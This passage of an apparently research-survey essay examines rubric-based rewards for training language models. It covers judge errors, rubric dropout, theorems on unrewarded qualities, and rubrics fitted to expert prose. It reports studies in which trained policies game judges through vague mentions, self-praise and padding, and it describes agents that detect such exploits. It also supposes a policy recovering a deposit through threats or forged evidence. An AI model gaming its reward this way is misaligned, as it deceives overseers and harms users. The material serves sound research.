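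Now suppose the mistakes depend on the wording. For the criterion about photographs, a judge might pass 5% of letters that don't mention them, 70% of letters with a vague remark such as "your photographs may help", and 95% of letters with a proper explanation. If one letter in twenty has a vague remark before training and the rest don't mention photographs, the judge is wrong only about 8% of the time, which looks better than 20%. But adding a vague remark raises the expected credit by 0.65, and turning it into a proper explanation adds only 0.25 more. If the policy ends up always writing vague remarks, the judge will be wrong 70% of the time.

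Experiments fit this account. Plesner and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which three of them added random errors to unit test results. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by only about one point.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added predictable errors to the reward to test their effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

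The model exploited a feature sooner when the feature was already relatively common in good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding each feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. On the medical tasks, blessings were about equally common in both, and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation took until step 460. When a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the model produces it more often and receives the bonus for it sooner. Vague mentions of relevant topics are common in good answers, which suggests that a policy would fairly quickly find the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

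Real judges mostly make predictable errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts on them with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited more than a third of all criteria but never wrongly rejected more than 3.1%, which is more one-sided than random errors would be.

Randomness probably doesn't explain why Plesner and colleagues' judges did well, because those judges were also language models with habits that a policy could learn. Better judges and shorter runs are more likely reasons. None of these experiments settles the question, because none compares random and learnable errors at the same rate on the same task. A developer could do this by training one model on a weak judge's verdicts and another on a strong judge's verdicts, with enough of them flipped at random to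 match the weak judge's error rate. If the second model kept improving after the first began to decline, the pattern of errors would matter more than their number.

### Making mistakes harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues address this exploitation by hiding part of the rubric. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before computing the reward. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they are still comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time.

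The mathematics shows which answers this affects. Let u be an answer's lead over the average for its group when every criterion counts. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the expected lead is (1 − f)·u and its variance is

f(1 − f) × Σ w_k²·δ_k²,

where δ_k is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Take two answers that both lead by 6 points, with f at 50%. If one owes its lead to a single criterion with w_k·δ_k = 6, the variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9. If the other leads by 1 point on each of six criteria, the variance is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The reward for the one-trick answer is much less steady, which should slow the learning of such tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

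They trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the results on different questions.

| Sonnet's score | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped, average over steps 400–600 | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped, average over steps 400–600 | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| Full rubric, best single checkpoint | 31.2 | 67.5 |

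Dropping criteria clearly helped late in training, but stopping early would have helped more, because the model trained on the full rubric was better at its peak than the models trained with dropped criteria were on average later. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited fell only from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. This makes sense because a model that mentions everything vaguely will get credit it hasn't earned whichever criteria remain.

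Redundant criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and the program drops each independently with probability 50%, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results again. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most worsened the results, with a medical score of 27.0, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria.

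The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop early, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then calculate the probability the same policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or began to grow again midway through training, when the panel's score also levelled off.

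A developer can also look for the exploit itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late answers, guesses what changed and searches for the step where the change started. They didn't tell it which bonus they had planted. It found the start of the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. The agent doesn't repair the reward, and because all six runs contained a planted bonus, these results can't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

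In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the differences between two answers and writes criteria for those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict v_k from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average Σ w_k·v_k / Σ w_k. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. Exact checks for requirements such as length add to or subtract from the reward.

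In Jia and colleagues' experiments, judges averaged 89.4 on four tests of how well they match preferences when they compared answers, and 86.1 when they scored answers one at a time. Policies trained with comparisons averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks, versus 69.4 with separate scores and 68.4 with a learned reward model. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the policy exploited the judge, so these figures show that comparison gives a more accurate reward but not that it is harder to exploit.

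The drawback is that the judge writes new criteria for each pair, so a developer can read the general instructions before training but not the questions that will decide the reward. When the judge had to write its criteria from the prompt alone, its score on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7 to 86.2. This is awkward for anyone who, like Weng and colleagues, wants to fix the specification in advance.

### Whether narrower questions make a judge more reliable

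Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical runs used the same questions, but wrong credit grew in only one of them. Narrow questions alone therefore don't make a judge reliable. Showing judges one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric also made little difference, changing their agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

Rewriting the questions could help more. Criteria with several requirements account for 36.0% of the wrong credits, and another 16.6% went to answers that made the right claim but omitted a reason or qualification the criterion also required. Splitting all of these criteria into separate questions might prevent up to about half of the mistakes, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. In most of the other cases, the judge read a single requirement too loosely. The developer would have to word the question so that a loose reading fails, for instance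 by asking the judge to copy out the sentence that names 31 May. A program can then check part of the judgement exactly, by confirming that the sentence is in the letter and contains the date.

Narrow questions seem to make weaker judges more accurate, as the ranking tests by Weng and colleagues suggested. But those tests used existing answers, and accuracy on existing answers did not predict the problem here.

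Narrowing the question probably makes a judge somewhat more reliable, and it certainly makes the judge easier to audit. Each of the 53,447 wrong credits was for a particular criterion, and the judge had given a reason that someone could check against the answer. If the reward had been a single mark out of ten, Mahmoud and colleagues would have seen two judges' marks diverge but would have had much less evidence about why.

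An audit before training isn't enough, though, because the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria at that stage. The audit also needs to cover letters the policy writes later in training, where the most informative verdicts are those that have newly changed to yes. A tenancy adviser could read fifty of these every 25 steps, taking an hour or two each time, and would easily notice a run of vague remarks about photographs.

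## What training does to qualities the reward leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate judge would score only what the rubric covers. Draft A of the Reyes letter earned 14 points out of 15 from accurate verdicts, because none of the seven questions covered the wording it gave her to copy. Economists and AI researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, training on an incomplete reward makes the omitted qualities worse. How much worse they get depends on those assumptions, some of which hold only partly for letters and reports.

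### Why omitted qualities get worse

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the problem in 1991 for employees with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the economists' example of a teacher. If pay depends on pupils' test scores, the teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A school may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary.

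*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds a similar model for AI. A person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the AI system's reward includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system keeps changing the world until it can't increase its reward any further.

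Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the total value to the person falls below any given level. Raising any attribute far enough must eventually do more harm than good, which diminishing returns tend to ensure, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In their example, a video site rewards advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens when any other pair of attributes is rewarded instead.

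The second theorem applies less strongly to a letter, because the harm is limited. Reyes could lose her deposit and her reference by following terrible advice. The first theorem requires only a scarce resource, which in a 300-word letter is words. A sentence that earns a point can displace one that doesn't.

### A worked example

Suppose a report's quality is √coverage + √accuracy, and a model has 100 units of effort to divide between the two. Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the one before. If the reward is √coverage + w√accuracy, where w should be 1, the model maximizes the reward by putting w² times as much effort into accuracy as into coverage.

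| Weight on accuracy | Effort on coverage | Effort on accuracy | Quality | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 77% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 71% |

Leaving accuracy out of the reward lowers quality nearly six times as much as giving it half its proper weight. This is a good theoretical argument for including a holistic judge. If the judge scores quality correctly and its score counts as much as the coverage score, the reward becomes 2√coverage + √accuracy, and quality reaches 13.4. Even a judge that weights qualities badly helps, provided it gives accuracy some weight. Phasing out the overall score, as Weng and colleagues did, removes this protection.

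The example assumes that returns diminish and that the two qualities add. Without diminishing returns, a wrong weight can be as bad as an omission. If quality were coverage + 1.5 × accuracy, a model rewarded for accuracy at half its proper weight would still put all its effort into coverage and reach 100 instead of 150. If the two qualities multiplied, omission would be even worse, because a thorough report with no accuracy would have zero quality, while an 80/20 split would still give 80% of the best result.

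The example also assumes that effort on coverage does not improve accuracy. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on this distinction. Looking up more of the tenancy law would probably help a model both cover more points and get them right. If each unit of effort on coverage improved accuracy by even as much as a tenth of a unit of effort on accuracy would, rewarding coverage alone would give 13.2 out of a possible 14.5, or 91%.

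Finally, the example assumes that only the reward drives the model's behaviour. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption with a number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to aims the model already shares with its designer. A quality with true weight w and reward weight r then has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, which is (1 − λ)w if the reward omits it. If λ is 0.5 and coverage has its correct weight, omitting accuracy leaves it with half its true weight, so quality is again 13.4. If λ is 0.9, quality drops to 10.9. A model that starts with good habits and receives only light training may therefore lose little quality.

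Wang and Huang prove that qualities the reward omits never get more effort than they should, and conclude that reward hacking is a permanent feature of training. They add that the problem grows with the number of tools a model can use, because each pair of tools (45 pairs for ten tools) can interact in ways nobody scores.

The number of omitted qualities doesn't show how much they matter. If accuracy were worth only a tenth as much as coverage, the best possible quality would be 10.05, and leaving accuracy out would reduce that by half a percent. The verification position can still be right despite the theorem, as long as what the checks omit is worth little.

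### Accurate judging of an incomplete rubric

The qualities left out of the rubrics mattered a lot in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Their strong judge mostly applied the medical rubrics correctly, so they could test whether the rubrics themselves were making the model worse. The same three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

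On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for concision and 1.02 overall. Training with the weak judge did more damage. The best of the four main runs used the strong judge on science, and even there the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 12,956 criteria by what they required. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the content is correct, or require something to be absent, had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more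 false ones.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put most of their weight, about 76%, on the presence of something. HealthBench scores were the main independent evidence that the strong judge had improved the model. That evidence now looks weaker, because a benchmark with the same bias as the training rubrics can miss the same damage.

These results don't prove that the unbalanced rubrics caused the decline. Nobody ran the obvious test of training a second model on rubrics with the weights evened out. The evaluators are also models, and a judge without a rubric may overlook a missing fact that a doctor would consider essential. That could explain some of the preference for shorter answers, but not why factual correctness fell. A blind comparison by doctors would provide better evidence than another panel of models.

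### Contents can be listed, mistakes cannot

Rubrics mostly list things to include because the ways a response can go wrong are too many to list. A tenancy adviser could probably write down every useful point about a withheld deposit in an afternoon, but not every possible fault in a letter about it, such as naming the wrong court, inventing a fee, burying the urgent step under background or recommending a threat.

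In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) discuss a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a correct but irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks, and Rezaei and colleagues present the first addition as a merit the rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion rewarding that claim would reward a mistake. Adding criteria for good content therefore helps only if someone checks that the content is true.

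The criterion "contains nothing false or irrelevant" is easy to write in English and covers mistakes nobody has thought of, so the obstacle isn't a lack of expressiveness. The criterion is harder to judge because it is broad. A judge can confirm that a letter mentions 31 May by finding one sentence, but has to check every sentence to confirm that nothing is false.

A program can turn much of this back into narrow questions. A 300-word letter has only about 20 sentences, even though the possible mistakes are unlimited. A judge could check whether each sentence is correct under the law in the prompt and whether Reyes needs it. Deductions for bad sentences would offset the incentive to keep adding material. For concision, which fell furthest in the medical experiment, a word limit is an exact check that takes almost no computation.

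Questions about individual sentences would still miss conflicts between them. Draft A contains advice for Reyes to stay courteous and then supplies an insult. A 20-sentence letter has 190 pairs of sentences that might clash in this way. Order and tone also depend on the whole letter. The case for using a holistic judge is stronger for these faults than for accuracy or length.

### Stopping before the damage

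If the harm comes from training too long on an incomplete reward, a developer can stop earlier. Suppose a model starts with 25 units of effort on coverage and 25 on accuracy, for a quality of √25 + √25 = 10. Training that rewards only coverage first teaches the model to use another 50 units, all on coverage. Quality is then √75 + √25 = 13.7, or 97% of the best possible. Further training moves effort from accuracy to coverage until quality is back at 10. A developer who stops before that shift gets nearly the full benefit, even though the reward omits half the task.

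Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly conclude that if a system has to leave omitted attributes as it found them, any gain in the reward is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits good changes as well as bad ones.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version that they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, some reward containing that much information, pursued with the right amount of optimization pressure, does better than a policy chosen with no information. The theorem establishes only that such a reward exists, not that a particular rubric is one or when to stop optimizing.

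The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop training. The signal that Mahmoud and colleagues derived from the policy's own probabilities doesn't help, because it tracks how well answers satisfy the rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer needs an assessment that doesn't use the rubric, such as a regular blind comparison with the original model. If the results of those comparisons never enter the reward, training doesn't directly push the policy to exploit them.

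### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can also change the reward when an omitted quality starts to suffer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in theory. At regular intervals, the developer picks the attributes that matter most in the current state and rewards those. If the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, each round improves the outcome until the attributes matter equally. In the worked example, the developer would reward accuracy whenever it fell behind, which requires noticing that it has.

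Rezaei and colleagues use a model to find criteria missing from the rubric. At each training step, the model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric.

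When a reward leaves out some criteria, the training step it produces differs from the step a complete reward would produce by at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor for how sensitive the policy is to changes in its parameters. This guarantees that omitting minor criteria does little harm at any one step. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that omitting major criteria does a lot of harm.

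They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured on AlpacaEval how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's. The second column corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Overall score from a model | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
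| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| The same, plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 |

After the correction, the new criteria add only 2.4 to 3.5 points to the human-written rubric's result, though the uncorrected figures make them look very effective. The rubric's own gain of 16.4 points disappears. The fixed general criteria, which Viswanathan and colleagues introduced to catch off-topic answers, do about as well as one of the two updating methods. The table also gives little support to the judgement position, because training on an overall score produced the lowest corrected result.

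*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. A larger model reads several reports on the same question, along with the searches behind them. It then writes positive criteria for useful findings the rubric lacks and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look precise.

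Training with the changing rubric produced an average score on three benchmarks up to 2 points higher than training with a rubric fixed beforehand. The advantage grew over the course of training, as one would expect if training kept exposing new gaps in the rubric. It was still small compared with the 11.7 points that the full course of reinforcement learning added on four benchmarks.

The information used to write the rubrics also mattered. In a separate test, the average score started at 54.7. Training on rubrics a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and training on rubrics written after a web search raised it to 56.7. Using one general rubric for every question barely raised it, to 54.8.

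To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues retain the added criteria on which current answers differ most and delete any on which all answers score the same. This saves money but may weaken the defence against old tricks. For example, once reports stop copying their sources, they all score the same on the criterion against copying, so it is deleted. If the copying returns, the model has to detect it again. A developer could avoid this by keeping negative criteria permanently.

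If the rubric changes during training, the developer can't read the whole reward beforehand, which is also a drawback of Jia and colleagues' pairwise criteria. If a model misjudges what makes a good answer, that error can also enter the reward partway through training.

### Looking for the gaps before training

Two other methods try to complete the rubric in advance. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a model drafts criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones that separate the answers better. The system discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

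The researchers tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs of answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time. A rubric written from the prompt alone lowered this to 42.9%, below chance, so an incomplete rubric can be worse than none. Showing the rubric's author some sample answers raised accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method reached 73.3%. About three points of the full method's accuracy came from giving less weight to overlapping criteria.

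This method mostly finds finer distinctions among merits, whereas *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures directly. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the usual judge gives it full marks and a second judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the revised rubric catches the error.

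This automates half of Sadler's proposed test for a set of criteria by searching for work that meets them all but still isn't good. For the Reyes letter, it might well produce something like Draft A before any training.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best earlier method and 70.11% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The splitting method scored 72.11%, and on safety questions it did nine points worse than the direct rubrics. Splitting may add more things for an answer to include, which is unhelpful when the right response is to refuse.

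The improvement depended on having the attacking model write out deliberately bad answers. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the model only described possible defects, and to 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on JudgeBench, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

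Yang and colleagues then trained three small models and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 28.9 before training, 30.2 with direct rubrics and 33.6 with repaired ones. These results are encouraging, but the team didn't check the trained models for new exploits. Seven rounds of attack are also a brief search compared with the thousands of answers a policy writes in training. The method can't repair a defect that the second judge fails to recognise. Like the keyword rewards built from reference answers, the method moves judgement to before training.

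### How much a safe objective has to specify

All these repairs would be futile if a good reward required more information than anyone could supply. Marklund and colleagues prove something close to this for very capable systems. They consider a designer who fixes a reward in advance and an agent that learns how the world works and then maximises the reward perfectly. To keep the true value of the outcome above a safety threshold V, the reward must contain at least

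(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here ε is roughly the value that results when a perfect agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. The number p is the chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that an agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about. It refers to the outcome for which this chance is highest.

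With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits, which is then multiplied by 1/p. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the reward needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. The designer doesn't know which good outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the reward has to identify a huge number of alternatives. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs.

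Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover any objective that current AI development produces. That is doubtful for ordinary writing. If the outcome is the letter itself, a capable model can produce any letter it chooses, so p is 1 and the large factor disappears. Good letters are very rare among all possible texts, but even if ε were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound would be about 1,660 bits, or roughly 200 bytes, which is less than a short rubric. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that good writing is impossible to specify, though a low bound doesn't prove that it is easy.

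The other conditions fit writing poorly too. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of any other, whereas two letters that differ by a comma are almost equally good. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes but still assumes the groups are unrelated. The theorem also assumes an agent that optimises perfectly, while the training runs described so far stop after hundreds or thousands of steps. Its definition of catastrophe assumes that an untrained agent would leave a reasonably good world alone, but an untrained language model writes gibberish, so optimisation has no comparable good state to destroy. Only the condition that the reward is fixed in advance matches common practice.

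The conditions are closer to being met when the reward depends on what happens after the model writes the text. Suppose the tenants' service scored each letter by how much money the landlord returned, and gave the model access to email and the court's filing system. The outcome would then depend on the landlord, the court and everything the model did. A capable enough policy might recover the deposit through threats or forged evidence, and the service would have to rule out such methods without knowing which ones the policy would find.

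## Writing: whether a written standard can capture good prose

A reader can judge a story or the introduction to a research paper almost entirely from what is on the page, whereas a letter of advice can read well and still lose a tenant her deposit. If a story or introduction gets the wrong reward, the likely cause is therefore the written standard or the model applying it, rather than missing information. Experts have also written plenty of good prose, so researchers can check whether a standard rates it highly.

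### Judges that prefer the model's version

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from well-written computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A model judge then saw each pair in both orders and chose the version it thought was better overall. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the model-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

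Ordinary rubrics did even worse. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote four to six weighted criteria for the missing section, and a judge scored both versions from 0 to 10 on each. The model-written version won every time. The model that wrote the rubrics had instructions to cover the specific claims, methods and results that the section had to convey, so it produced long lists of content. A replacement that included material from the whole paper met more of the criteria than the original, whose author had left the details for other sections. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied also favoured inclusion.

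The Meta team assumed that the experts' versions were better and did not ask readers to compare the two, so some of the replacements may have been improvements. But judges also err where experts have given their opinion. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality. On the pairs from a collection of AI paragraphs that professional writers had edited, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 37.8% of the time and OpenAI's o3 41.4%, both worse than guessing. Those models are old, but the Meta results suggest that newer ones have a similar bias.

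### Fitting a rubric to expert prose

The Meta team kept the rubrics but changed how a model writes them. Their method, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), starts with a short set of instructions for turning the rest of a paper into a rubric for the missing section. One model follows the instructions to write the rubric, a judge uses it to score the expert's version and a model's version, and a program subtracts the average model score from the average expert score. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then rewrites the instructions to widen this gap. It sees the scores, the names of the criteria and the judge's one-line reasons, starting with the worst failures, but not the sections themselves. A cap of about 1,600 words makes it merge criteria instead of continually adding them.

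The first run used only 13 papers, eight for fitting and five for testing. On the test papers, the experts' sections initially averaged 3.4 out of 10, while those by Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, averaged 7.6. The experts' average passed the model's at the fourth revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points at the fifth. By the end of the run, the experts' average had risen to 5.0 and the model's had fallen to 2.7.

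The best instructions put 35% to 40% of the weight on whether a section sticks to its purpose. A single minor detail that belongs elsewhere in the paper limits the score on that criterion to 5. The other criteria cover selecting what matters, avoiding padding and including the few precise details that the section needs. Leaving something out can now raise a writer's score, which was impossible under the original checklists.

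About three quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model, and the experts still got only half marks. The rubric therefore describes the model's faults much better than the experts' strengths. This is roughly what we would expect from Sibley's argument that plain features can rule out a quality but can't guarantee it.

Some of the rules are also doubtful as general standards. The instructions say that an abstract may describe broad gains but not exact results, and that a related-work section may not mention the paper's own method. Many good papers break both rules. The rules probably help because models overdo these things, much as a teacher might ban adverbs for a student who overuses them.

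A more basic worry is that any sign of who wrote a text will widen the gap, even if it has nothing to do with quality. The researchers told Kimi to avoid "superficial tells", and one test suggests that this partly worked. The experts' sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best-written papers, 0.95 in average ones and 0.37 in poorly written ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship would have produced similar gaps in all three groups. However, the team measured writing quality with ratings from Muse Spark and used the same kind of rating to pick the 13 papers, so a holistic judge decided which papers counted as expert work. The fiction and Wikipedia experiments avoid this problem by relying on literary prizes and Wikipedia's own quality reviews.

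### Training on the fitted rubrics

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After one round, they fitted a second rubric to the faults the trained model still had, and trained on both rubrics. They kept a third rubric for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the final scores, on a scale where the human originals are set at 10.

| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric |
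|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubric | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first two | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model outscored the human originals on the rubric it was trained on, but its score on the second rubric fell from 10.4 to 7.0 and its score on the third didn't change. If the team had stopped there and reported only the training rubric, the model would have appeared to write better academic prose than humans. The second round recovered the loss on the second rubric and produced a real gain on the third.

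The second rubric also scores eight of the ten models in the full comparison, including the untrained Qwen, above the human authors. This makes sense if it mainly lists faults of the first-round model that the other models don't share. In that case, each rubric is closer to an editor's notes on one writer than to a general account of good prose. The researchers therefore ranked writers by their lowest score on the three rubrics. The trained model came first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. However, the trained model had trained on two of the three rubrics, and the two models tied on the third.

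In blind comparisons based on their own papers, which they know well, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1. Margins this large are very unlikely to be luck. But the readers had designed the method, and they compared the trained model only with the untrained one. The comparisons therefore show that the writing improved, but not whether it came close to the experts' level.

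For the story task, the model read about 2,500 words from a lesser-known novel by a Nobel laureate or an early Pulitzer winner and wrote roughly the next 300. The untrained model often used similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". One round of training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. However, the team scored the stories with the same kind of rubric it had used in training, and the papers show how misleading such scores can be after a single round.

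On Wikipedia sections the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect the training judge was too weak. Another possible reason is that an encyclopedia section needs facts as well as style. Most of those facts had to come from the model's weights, and a 27-billion-parameter model stores fewer facts than a frontier model.

### Counting features of the prose

Without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it. The team therefore had a program check each section's length. A section got full credit if it was 88% to 115% as long as the original, and the credit fell to zero over a further 20%.

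Training on the story rubric caused another problem that the judge missed. The model's sentences doubled in length, and it used fewer paragraphs. To correct this, the researchers added a reward for 12 features that a short program can measure, including sentence length, paragraph count, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, the program computes

z = |x − h| / σ,

where x is the value in the model's passage, h is the value in the passage the author actually wrote, and σ is the standard deviation across human texts. The feature scores 1 if z is at most 1, and the score then falls in a straight line to a minimum at z = 4. If the minimum is 0, a feature two standard deviations away scores 2/3. The program averages the 12 scores and multiplies the rubric reward by the result, so no single feature can reduce the reward by more than a twelfth of its value.

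| Story passages | Human authors | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code fixed most of the drift without changing the rubric score. Dashes remained rare, and vocabulary variety, which had fallen slightly, did not recover. The judge gave the same score whether sentences averaged 20 words or 27, a difference that a reader of fiction would probably notice.

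Like the keyword rewards of Jiang and colleagues, this one needs a reference text for every training example. A fixed target for all prose would work badly. *What is Good?* (2026) applied standard readability formulas to 30 texts of different kinds. News articles scored as the hardest to read, at a US school grade level of 12.2. Literary prose was in the middle of the range at 7.2 but ranked above news articles for quality. Neither simpler nor more complex writing was consistently better.

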